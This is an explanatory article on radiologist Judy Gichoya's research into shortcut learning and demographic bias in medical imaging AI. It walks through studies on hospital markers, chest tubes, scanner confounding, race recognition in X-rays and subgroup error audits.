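# Judy Gichoya on shortcut learning in medical imaging AI

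## What is shortcut learning in radiology AI, and why does Gichoya see it as a danger to patients?

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in its training data but is not what the model should detect. In radiology, the cue may be a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray, the make of the scanner, or a tube that a doctor has already put in the patient's chest. A model that relies on such a cue can score well in testing and still miss disease in patients whose images lack the cue.

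Judy Gichoya is an interventional radiologist (a doctor who performs procedures guided by imaging) and informatics researcher at Emory University. She trained as a physician in Kenya during the HIV epidemic. She told Brown (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, that clinics there lacked even basic records of who was dying and who was getting treatment. She is the last and corresponding author of *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023), a review in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. The review aims to explain how shortcuts bias imaging models and how developers might detect and reduce that bias.

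### How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

An image classifier starts with a large pile of scans and a label for each one, say "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The labels usually come from a program that reads the radiologists' written reports. The network turns the pixels of a scan into a probability *p* that the label is positive. Training then compares *p* with the label *y* (1 for positive, 0 for negative) through a loss function, typically the cross-entropy:

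loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is close to zero when *p* is near the label and grows without limit as *p* approaches the opposite label. An optimization routine repeatedly adjusts the network's millions of weights to lower the average loss, until the loss stops falling.

That formula doesn't refer to lungs, so the network can use any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss. A bright letter in the corner of the image is sharp and looks much the same every time, while pneumonia is faint and varied, so if both predict the label, the letter is easier to fit. Gichoya explains this with cows and camels in *Shortcuts Causing Bias in Medical Imaging*, a talk for critical-care doctors that is part of an online course the Society of Critical Care Medicine released in April 2025. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand,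 a network can sort the animals by background without learning their shapes.

The letter predicts pneumonia only because something else connects the two. Suppose one hospital puts a distinctive letter on its images and also treats sicker patients. The hospital is then a confounder, a variable linked to both the image and the diagnosis, which makes an unrelated feature look informative. The letter is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in this dataset but isn't a sign of the disease.

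Ordinary testing does not expose the problem because developers test the model on scans from the same hospitals that were held back from training. These scans carry the same markers as the training scans, so the shortcut works on them too. Developers usually measure performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. External validation is a harder test because it uses data from institutions that supplied none of the training data. This introduces a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

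### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Gichoya's most frequent example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

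A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai portion of the joint test set and 0.733 on the NIH portion. Scoring much higher on the combined set than on either hospital's images alone makes sense only if part of its score came from telling the hospitals apart.

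In the combined collection, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the pneumonia-free images came from NIH. A model could therefore score well while ignoring the lungs, just by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given a random pneumonia image and a random pneumonia-free image, it would order them correctly about 73% of the time and tie about 25% of the time. Counting each tie as half, its AUC would be roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this trivial model on their test set and got 0.861.

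They also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that its predictions were especially influenced by the metal tokens technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions on average.

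This evidence doesn't yet prove that the pneumonia model relied on which hospital a patient came from. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
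|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more accurately the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model performed on data from the hospitals it was trained on, but every unbalanced model did worse on data from Indiana than the balanced one. This is about as close as the field has come to a controlled experiment on shortcut learning.

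The external figures from Zech and colleagues are imprecise because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases. Models trained at a single hospital did not perform significantly worse on the Indiana images, although they did perform worse on images from each other's hospitals. Banerjee and colleagues also overstate the result in their 2023 review when they write that AI uses the markers of portable intensive-care scanners as surrogates for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues raised reliance on portable scanners only as a possibility. They demonstrated reliance on the hospital, and their heat maps of the tokens came from the network that identified hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia.

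### Hip fractures and the scanner

Shortcuts can arise within a single health system as well as when data from several hospitals are pooled, because patients with different risks are scanned in different rooms, at different hours and on different machines. Gichoya points out in her talk that a suspected hip fracture that arrives in the middle of the night is more likely to be real than one checked at a daytime orthopedic clinic.

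In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai to train models to predict 20 things: fracture, five patient traits such as age and body mass index, and 14 facts about the care process, such as the scanner, the technician and the day of the week. The models predicted all 20 better than chance. They identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00, whether the doctor had ordered the image as a priority with 0.79, and fracture, the only one of the 20 a radiologist would look for, with 0.78.

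To test whether the fracture model was detecting fractures, the researchers kept every fracture in the test set and changed the comparison group. With randomly chosen fracture-free images, the AUROC was 0.77. Matching patients on age and sex, which many developers would consider careful, lowered it only to 0.76. Matching on symptoms and body mass index as well lowered it to 0.67. When the researchers also matched on the care process, including the scanner used, it fell to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

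The same paper includes a counterexample. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. This test was easier because there were fewer variables to match on. But the Australian model also had about twice as many training images, with a fracture rate of 12% instead of 3%. It used much higher resolution and first cropped each image to the hip joint. The Mount Sinai model had only 572 fracture images to learn from, shrunk to 299 pixels a side. The comparison suggests that neural networks don't inevitably learn shortcuts, but tend to when the real signal is weak or blurred.

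### Knees, beer and the onion

In a 2024 study described in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection, to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. There is no medical explanation for how well the networks did, though *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls the bean model's accuracy moderate. The networks more plausibly relied on differences between clinical sites and X-ray equipment, since people at different sites may also eat and drink differently. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

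Gichoya draws a more practical lesson from the same study, that when one shortcut is removed, the model finds another. "It's almost like peeling an onion," she told the critical-care doctors. The images came from five hospitals, and a model could tell which hospital an image came from. The visualizations pointed more strongly to a metal bar between the patient's knees, which differed slightly between hospitals, than to the letter marker, where she would have looked as a radiologist. Hill also reports that attempts to remove the confounding cues helped only marginally, because the networks began using others they had not used before.

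The comparison fits what Zech and colleagues saw, where most regions of an X-ray could be used to identify its hospital. It also undercuts the usual safeguard of having an expert look at a heat map, since the expert may not recognize the cue. However, the Australian hip model suggests that good labels and a close crop can remove enough shortcuts to leave the disease as a model's main source of information.

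### Pneumothorax and the chest tube

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and kill. The standard treatment for a serious one is a chest tube, or drain, that lets the air out. Hospitals take X-rays before and after inserting the tube, so many of the images labeled positive for pneumothorax show patients who have already been diagnosed and treated.

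Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues, in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), tested two algorithms trained on public data. Radiologists annotated 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of them with a pneumothorax, for the size of the air pocket and the presence of tubes. The algorithms reached overall AUROCs of 0.704 and 0.765 for one-sided cases. The researchers then compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax, and the algorithms could no longer tell these groups apart. When only the patients with a pneumothorax had tubes, one algorithm reached an AUROC of 0.875 for large air pockets.

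In the evaluation set of the follow-up paper, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), 75% of one-sided pneumothorax cases had tubes, compared with 13% of the controls. By the arithmetic used above for hospitals, a detector that detected only tubes would score about 0.81 on those images. The best of the established algorithms scored 0.778.

The follow-up also tried a remedy in which experts outlined the air pocket on the training images, so that training rewarded finding the right place as well as the right label. An intermediate version, with outlines on only about half its positive images, scored 0.767 on cases with tubes and 0.601 on cases without. The final version scored 0.892 and 0.831, but it also had images from more hospitals, including some from the test site, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement. Graf, Sitek and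 colleagues (2020), in *Detection of missed pneumothorax on chest x-rays*, took another approach and added a tube detector to pick out the X-rays without tubes where a pneumothorax might have gone unnoticed.

Most of these older studies concern networks that learned from labeled images alone. Many current systems learn from much larger collections of X-rays and radiologists' reports together. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one such system, MedCLIP. They froze the part that processes images, attached 17 small classifiers at successive depths, and trained only those classifiers to detect pneumothorax. The deepest classifier reached an AUROC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on X-rays without. An older network on the same NIH collection had shown a far wider gap, with 0.940 on X-rays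 with drains and 0.770 on those without.

That looks like progress, but the comparison is a weak test of whether the model relies on drains, because Pedersen and colleagues split both the ill and the healthy X-rays by drain. When every patient in a group has a drain, its presence cannot help the model rank them. Rueckel's crossed comparison would be more revealing. Software also produced the drain labels for the healthy X-rays, and three of the five images the researchers inspected closely showed a drain despite being labelled as having none. The model's confidence rose for positive cases only in the late layers, where earlier work had located small, local shortcuts. But a pneumothorax is also fairly local, so this does not show that the model was using the drain. The strongest finding is that the model was poorly calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities did not match how often the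 disease was present. MedCLIP probably still relies on drains to some extent, and the evidence does not show that scale has solved the problem.

### From a chest tube to a missed patient

Gichoya sees this as a danger because a chest tube means that a clinician has already found and treated the pneumothorax. The patients who need the algorithm are those whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed, and they have no tube. A model that relies on tubes therefore performs best on the patients who need it least. If the hospital also uses the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, a missed case can go to the back of the queue.

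An invented example shows how an average conceals this. Take 100 patients with a pneumothorax, 80 with tubes and 20 without.

| Invented example | Patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest tube | 80 | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| Without a chest tube | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 84 | 16 | 84% |

The model misses most of the untreated patients, who make up a fifth of the group and three quarters of the misses. Its overall sensitivity, the share of ill patients it finds, is still 84%, which would sound respectable in a report. This is why Gichoya, in her interview with Brown, advises clinicians to look at performance across different populations and settings rather than settle for aggregate accuracy.

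External validation may not expose a model that relies on chest tubes to detect pneumothorax. When a model relies on one hospital's marker, its AUROC drops at the next hospital and someone notices. But doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so that shortcut can keep working. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that models exploiting common medical practice might generalize well and still be of little clinical use. Only measuring performance separately on untreated patients would reveal the problem.

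Gichoya gives one example from her own hospital. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine talk, she says Emory runs five algorithms, two of which triage scans for bleeding inside the skull and for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Both perform about 10% worse on outpatients. This worries her because somebody will probably notice if a patient collapses in an emergency room, but a patient who has gone home after the scan depends much more on the algorithm flagging the image.

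This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because she gives no cause for the drop and does not say which measure fell by 10%. A different mix of patients could explain it. Outpatients are less likely to have a bleed, and their bleeds may be smaller or older and so harder to see. Rarity alone can lower some measures, such as the share of alerts that are correct. If an algorithm finds 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of scans without one, about 76% of its alerts are correct when 15% of patients have a bleed, but only about 36% are when 3% do. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis, describes this dependence in real tools, with only 50 to 61% of alerts correct where bleeds are uncommon. Sensitivity and AUROC do not shift with rarity in this way, but both can fall when bleeds are harder to see.

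The outpatient gap is believable, since one of the studies in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) also found that a bleed detector performed worst in outpatients. A missed bleed is dangerous to the patient whatever the cause, but the fix depends on the cause, because removing a shortcut will not make a small bleed easier to see. Telling whether the gap comes from a shortcut or from smaller bleeds requires comparing inpatients and outpatients with similar bleeds. Gichoya and her Emory colleagues have begun work in that direction with *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025), which set out to break down a commercial model's performance by the type and location of the bleed as well as by patient group.

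## Do diagnostic models use a patient's race, sex or age as a shortcut?

Radiologists can see a metal token or a chest tube once someone points it out, but most believe that an X-ray doesn't show race. Yet in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that models more often called ill patients healthy, an error known as underdiagnosis, when the patients were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the American program for people on low incomes. The models had received only images, so Gichoya's group asked whether a network could tell a patient's race from the image alone.

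Race, sex and age are protected attributes, which means that treating people unequally because of them is a legal or ethical concern. A model that used one of them as a shortcut could fail for a whole subgroup of patients who share that attribute.

### Recognizing race in an image

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used three large chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory. Together these held about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The researchers also used smaller collections of chest CT scans, mammograms, and neck and hand X-rays. They relied on self-reported race, which they treated as a social and legal category rather than a genetic one. They compared Black and White patients, and also included Asian patients in the chest X-ray comparisons. They left out Hispanic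 patients because the collections recorded that category inconsistently, and Native American patients because there were too few.

They then trained standard networks to predict race from the images.

| Image type | AUROC for Black patients, same collection | AUROC for Black patients, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
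| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87–0.91 | not tested |
| Mammogram, whole exam | 0.81 | not tested |

The lowest external result for chest X-rays was 0.914, for Asian patients, when the researchers tested the Boston network on Emory images. Performance fell much further when the pneumonia model that relied on hospital differences was tested in Indiana. Most of the information the race networks used was present at all three institutions.

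Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether other factors could explain the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of similar body mass index. Disease labels alone reached at most 0.61, and the networks did about as well on X-rays with no finding as on the full collection. Because Black patients have denser bones on average, the researchers dimmed the brightest pixels, where bone appears, but the AUROC stayed near 0.95. Age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.65.

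A network trained on Boston images with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, which fits less well. The main text doesn't discuss the drop, which could come from a smaller training set or some reliance on disease.

Surprisingly, networks could still recognize a patient's race in degraded images. A low-pass filter keeps an image's coarse shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks could recognize race after either filter, unless the low-pass filter blurred the image severely. Some high-pass images no longer looked like X-rays to the radiologists on the team, yet the networks trained on them still performed well. Shrinking the images to 160 pixels a side left the AUROC above 0.95, and even 4-by-4-pixel images gave results better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

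No single region held the information either. In *Reading Race*, the study's 2021 preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues divided the X-rays into nine squares. Blanking out any one of them left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network given only one of the upper six squares still scored 0.81 to 0.88, although one given only the bottom middle square scored 0.60.

The study showed that information about self-reported race is spread widely through chest X-rays, and that networks can use it across several American hospitals. It did not identify what that information is.

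### What the race signal may consist of

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that how technicians take the image contributes to race recognition, and the view matters a great deal. The x-ray beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand. For those too ill to stand, a technician often brings a portable machine to the bed, and the beam passes from front to back. If one racial group gets more bedside images than another, the view carries information about both race and illness.

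This weakens one of the 2022 study's arguments. Gichoya and colleagues presumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients of every race the same way. They found that models could still recognize race within a single hospital and on a single type of equipment, but one machine can take different views. Lotter also reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view, which doesn't require knowing a patient's race.

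Studies of heart imaging also point to confounders. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at several institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other variables that differ between racial groups. Networks recognized race very accurately from cardiac MRI, but *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) located most of the signal outside the heart, including in the fat under the skin and in image artifacts.

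*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race recognition in chest X-rays largely to non-biological confounders, but its evidence is weaker than Lotter's. The method takes the cases a classifier is most confident about and describes in words how images of White and Asian patients differ. These descriptions don't show which differences the classifier relies on. Lotter's result is more persuasive because changing how the model handled the X-ray view also changed its errors.

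### From recognizing race to using it

Gichoya and colleagues worry that a model trained only to find disease might also learn to detect race and use it, even if race is not an input. In the preprint, they warn that if a model misclassified every Black patient because of race, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell. In the published paper, they call this "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging".

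That argument depends on three claims: that the image contains information about race, that a diagnostic model's features contain it, and that the diagnosis depends on it. The 2022 experiments are strong evidence for the first. But the researchers trained those networks to predict race, so their success is weak evidence about what a network trained to find pneumonia learns. The paper acknowledges that it "did not establish new disparities", but then says that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, which none of its experiments tested.

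The preprint includes a test of a diagnostic model's features that the published tables omit. A typical network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its features, and a final layer weights and adds them to produce a diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze everything but the final layer, and replaced that layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. These scores measure demographic encoding, the degree to which someone can read a patient's race, sex or age from a model's features.

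### Why encoding does not prove use

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed why that test can't establish whether a model uses race to diagnose. If the diagnosis comes from a score *w*·*f*, where *f* is the vector of features and *w* holds the final layer's weights, then training a new layer to read race finds a different set of weights, *v*. Its success shows that race can be read from *f* using *v*, which the diagnosis doesn't use. If the features of two racial groups with the same disease differ on average by a vector *d*, their average diagnostic scores differ by *w*·*d*, which can be zero even when *d* is large and race is easy to read.

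They then repeated the test on CheXpert with networks that could not have learned race as a shortcut to disease.

| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

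The photograph network was trained without X-rays, yet race could be predicted from its features as well as from those of the disease network. Even a network with random weights retained some information about race. The preprint's result therefore gives little reason to think that learning to diagnose made the network encode race. When Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict race, sex and disease together, its AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher. The results for sex followed the same pattern, with AUROCs above 0.90 from the photograph network.

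How strongly a model encodes race also depends on how researchers prepare the data. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) used one frontal image per patient and varied the images during training. They could predict race from their diagnostic network with an AUROC of only 0.64. On another hospital's images, blacking out everything outside the lung area lowered this AUROC from 0.62 to 0.57, but the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups hardly changed (0.078 before, 0.079 after).

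None of this proves that models ignore race, so Glocker and colleagues also compared error rates. They measured how often the models gave ill patients the label "no finding", which is a false positive. The rate was 23% for Black patients and 20% for White patients in CheXpert, and 25% and 19% in MIMIC-CXR. The researchers then resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates. The gap disappeared in CheXpert and shrank to about one percentage point in MIMIC-CXR. When they tested each model on the other hospital's patients, the original gaps largely remained, which also suggests that the gaps came from the mix of test patients rather than from something each model had learned.

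Resampling did not narrow the gap between Black and White patients for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In CheXpert, the model found 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. The researchers found no strong evidence that race was the reason, but their statistical tests suggested some link between race and the effusion score. They also warned that their plots could miss weak effects.

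Resampling helps explain a gap in a model's performance, but it doesn't remove the gap among a hospital's actual patients. If a model misses more disease in Black patients, they are still underdiagnosed, even when the cause is a difference in age or in the mix of diseases.

### Changing the encoding and watching the errors

A better test is to change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether its errors change too. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this by adding a second output to a diagnostic network to predict the attribute from the same features. During training, the signal from this output could strengthen the attribute in the features or, when reversed, remove it. They trained 125 versions, with five runs at each of 25 settings, and measured how strongly each version encoded the attribute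 and how unequal its errors were between patients. They counted it as a shortcut if the two rose and fell together.

The first test used age and pleural effusion in NIH X-rays. In one version of the training data, patients were removed until those with effusion were about 11 years older on average than those without. Among models trained on this skewed data, the better a model's features predicted age, the more unequal its errors were. The rank correlation between the error in predicting age and unfairness was −0.67, compared with a weak −0.22 for the original data and no significant correlation for age-balanced data. Models that encoded age equally well could differ greatly in fairness. Performance varied by about 47% per decade of age after training on the skewed data, but by 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

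They then tested for race, using models that diagnosed an enlarged heart in Black and White patients from CheXpert. Models that encoded race more strongly had more unequal errors (rank correlation 0.47), and some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original. This is the most direct evidence that a chest X-ray diagnosis can depend on encoded race.

The test has limits, some of which Brown and colleagues describe. It detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does, and small subgroups can make the results misleading. Training that removes information about race may also remove other information. For example, if use of the bedside view is correlated with race, weakening the model's encoding of race may also weaken its encoding of the view, and either change could explain the improvement in fairness.

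An acne classifier shows why the test is still worth running when a shortcut seems obvious. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance varied by up to 53% per decade of age. But changing the age encoding did not reliably change the unfairness (correlation −0.18, *p* = 0.07). The result was close to statistical significance, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut, but the main cause may lie elsewhere, for example in acne that looks different in older people or in poorer labels.

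Using a protected attribute isn't always wrong. Breast cancer is more common in women, and an algorithm that predicts pain from knee X-rays may help explain pain in Black patients that standard readings miss. Brown and colleagues therefore count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only when it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

Evidence from other types of scan is less direct. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work by the same group in which Alzheimer's classifiers appeared to use sex and race on brain MRI. That work compared the image regions that mattered for the disease with those that mattered for sex or race. An overlap suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one. For example, age-related shrinkage and Alzheimer's can affect the same part of the brain even if a classifier doesn't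 use one as a proxy for the other.

### Equal ranking, unequal errors

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models covering 13 findings and nine sources of features. Across all hospitals combined, one pneumothorax model wrongly flagged 34% of Asian patients' images and 11% of Hispanic patients' images. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so this comparison was partly between hospitals.

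Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC, but many did in their false alarm rates. In Boston, 107 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 images without the finding. At Stanford, 54 models did, with a median of 6. A model can rank patients equally well within each group and still give one group higher scores overall. If the same threshold is used for everyone, that group gets more false alarms and usually more correct detections.

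Differences in view and age did not account for all of this. When the researchers compared patients from the same hospital, in the same view and age band, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant gap in false alarms. Race may be shifting the scores, but so may other illnesses, their severity, or errors in the labels. The same pattern appeared with an untrained network's features and after pretraining on racially balanced data, so biased pretraining is probably not the main cause. The AUROC result does not rule out differences that would matter to patients, because the typical test in Boston could detect only those above roughly 0.08.

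The results for sex were similar. Most models in Boston had significant gaps in false alarms between men and women, but AUROC differed significantly in only one of the five datasets, mainly for enlarged hearts.

### Foundation models and age

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on many images, and reuse its features for different diagnostic tasks. If those features strongly encode demographics, every classifier built on them inherits that information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared one such model, pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, with an ordinary disease network. They looked at the directions in each model's features that mainly separated ill patients from healthy ones. Along these directions, sex and racial groups differed significantly in 10 of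 12 comparisons for the foundation model and 4 of 12 for the ordinary network.

Classifiers built on the foundation model also performed less evenly across patient groups. Relative to their own average, they were about 11% worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients and about 7% worse on "no finding" in women. They also performed worse overall than the ordinary network, so poor features may explain part of this. But a 2024 study that Gichoya co-authored, described in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, found that models with stronger demographic encoding had larger fairness gaps (differences in error rates between subgroups).

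*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a foundation model with radiologists. The model encoded more demographic information than the radiologists could recognize, and its fairness gaps were larger than theirs. It underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients in particular. Gichoya's hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the comparison doesn't show that the encoding caused the errors.

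In the 2025 conference abstract *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues in Gichoya's group used 1,304,022 chest X-rays to test how well three foundation models (Rad-DINO, CheXagent and a Google model) could tell normal images from abnormal ones. They counted "normal" as the positive result, so a false positive is a missed abnormality. The better of two classification methods reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97 on frontal images.

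The gaps were larger between age groups than between races or sexes. The share of abnormal images misclassified as normal differed by up to 27.8 percentage points between age groups, and the share of normal images misclassified as abnormal by up to 29.8 points. CheXagent had the smallest average gaps of the three models, about 6.7 points for each kind of error. Age gaps were especially wide with the more accurate classification method, so a high AUROC did not ensure similar error rates across age groups.

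Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that demographic signals in the features influence the classification. Their design can't show this because they measured gaps in errors without changing the encoding or matching patients on disease. Age is particularly hard to assess because older patients do have more abnormal X-rays. A model might use youth as a sign of health and miss disease in younger patients, which would fit the earlier underdiagnosis findings. Some age groups' images might also be harder to classify. Lotfinia and colleagues offer some support for this second explanation. Within hospitals, 64 of their 117 models had significant differences in AUROC by age, which a shift in scores alone would not produce.

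## How do Gichoya and her colleagues propose to find and remove shortcuts?

In their 2023 review, Banerjee and colleagues sort bias by whether it enters when developers collect the data, when they build the model, or when doctors use its output. Mammography is an example of bias in data collection. Black women are less likely to get the newer 3-D mammograms and usually get 2-D ones, so the type of image carries information about race. During modeling, a loss function averaged over all patients favors the largest group, because errors on a small group barely affect the average. The review's modeling examples also include a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. When doctors use the model, the way software displays a score or heat map can sway the radiologist who reads it.

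Only some of these are strictly shortcuts. The snow is one, although the problem came from the photographs and not the modeling. A misleading display is not a shortcut, because it can bias a decision even when the model has recognized the disease correctly, and retraining the model won't fix it.

### Counting errors by group

Banerjee and colleagues distrust overall accuracy because, when few of the test patients are ill, a biased model can have an accuracy of 90% and a sensitivity of only 50%. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model that misses 50 of them and wrongly flags 50 healthy patients is still right about 900 patients.

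| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ill patients | 50 | 50 |
| 900 healthy patients | 50 | 850 |

The model is right about 50 ill and 850 healthy patients, or 900 out of 1,000, but it misses half of the ill patients. A program that never flagged anyone would have the same accuracy, because it would be right about all 900 healthy patients.

The review therefore recommends that developers record true and false positive rates for disadvantaged subgroups before a model goes into use. Missing demographic data and small test sets make this difficult. Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, cite a survey of 23 chest X-ray collections in which only 8.7% reported race or ethnicity and 4.3% reported insurance status. They also cite a review of 86 external validation studies with a median of 240 cases, about 47% of them positive, or roughly 113 ill patients.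 A subgroup making up a tenth of those patients would have about 11, so each additional missed patient would lower its measured sensitivity by about 9 percentage points. Narrower subgroups, such as older Black women without insurance, would be even smaller.

Gichoya has since asked for more than rates. Her slides for the National Academies call shortcut learning "a grand challenge" and list benchmarks and "FP audits", meaning audits of false positives. An auditor looks for what the images of healthy patients flagged by the model have in common. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin cancer model that raised 40% more false alarms when clinicians had marked the skin. If a model relied on chest tubes to detect pneumothorax, its false alarms would include many patients with a tube but no pneumothorax, which would reveal the shortcut.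 But the patients harmed are those whose pneumothorax the model misses, so an audit should examine their images too.

### Testing at another hospital

Gichoya stresses external validation more than any other proposal. In her Society of Critical Care Medicine talk, she calls it "very, very important" and says that developers should look for the reason when performance drops. But external validation can miss some shortcuts, like the chest tube, because they also work at a second hospital.

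DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed this with networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. As was common at the time, they took their 408 COVID images from one collection, assembled from publications and websites, and their COVID-free images from the NIH. Anything that distinguished the two collections therefore predicted the disease perfectly. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their performance. The drop remained when the researchers tried simpler networks, and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

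External validation had caught part of the problem, but shortcuts may also explain some of the performance that remained. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in the Spanish images, so a COVID model could use either one in both places, though this doesn't show that it did. The evidence on how patients were positioned is stronger. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the collarbone region to the top edge of an image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, and ill and healthy patients in the Spanish data differed in positioning in the same way. Half of the performance had already disappeared in external validation, so if positioning contributed to the rest, the disease itself accounted for less than half of the original performance.

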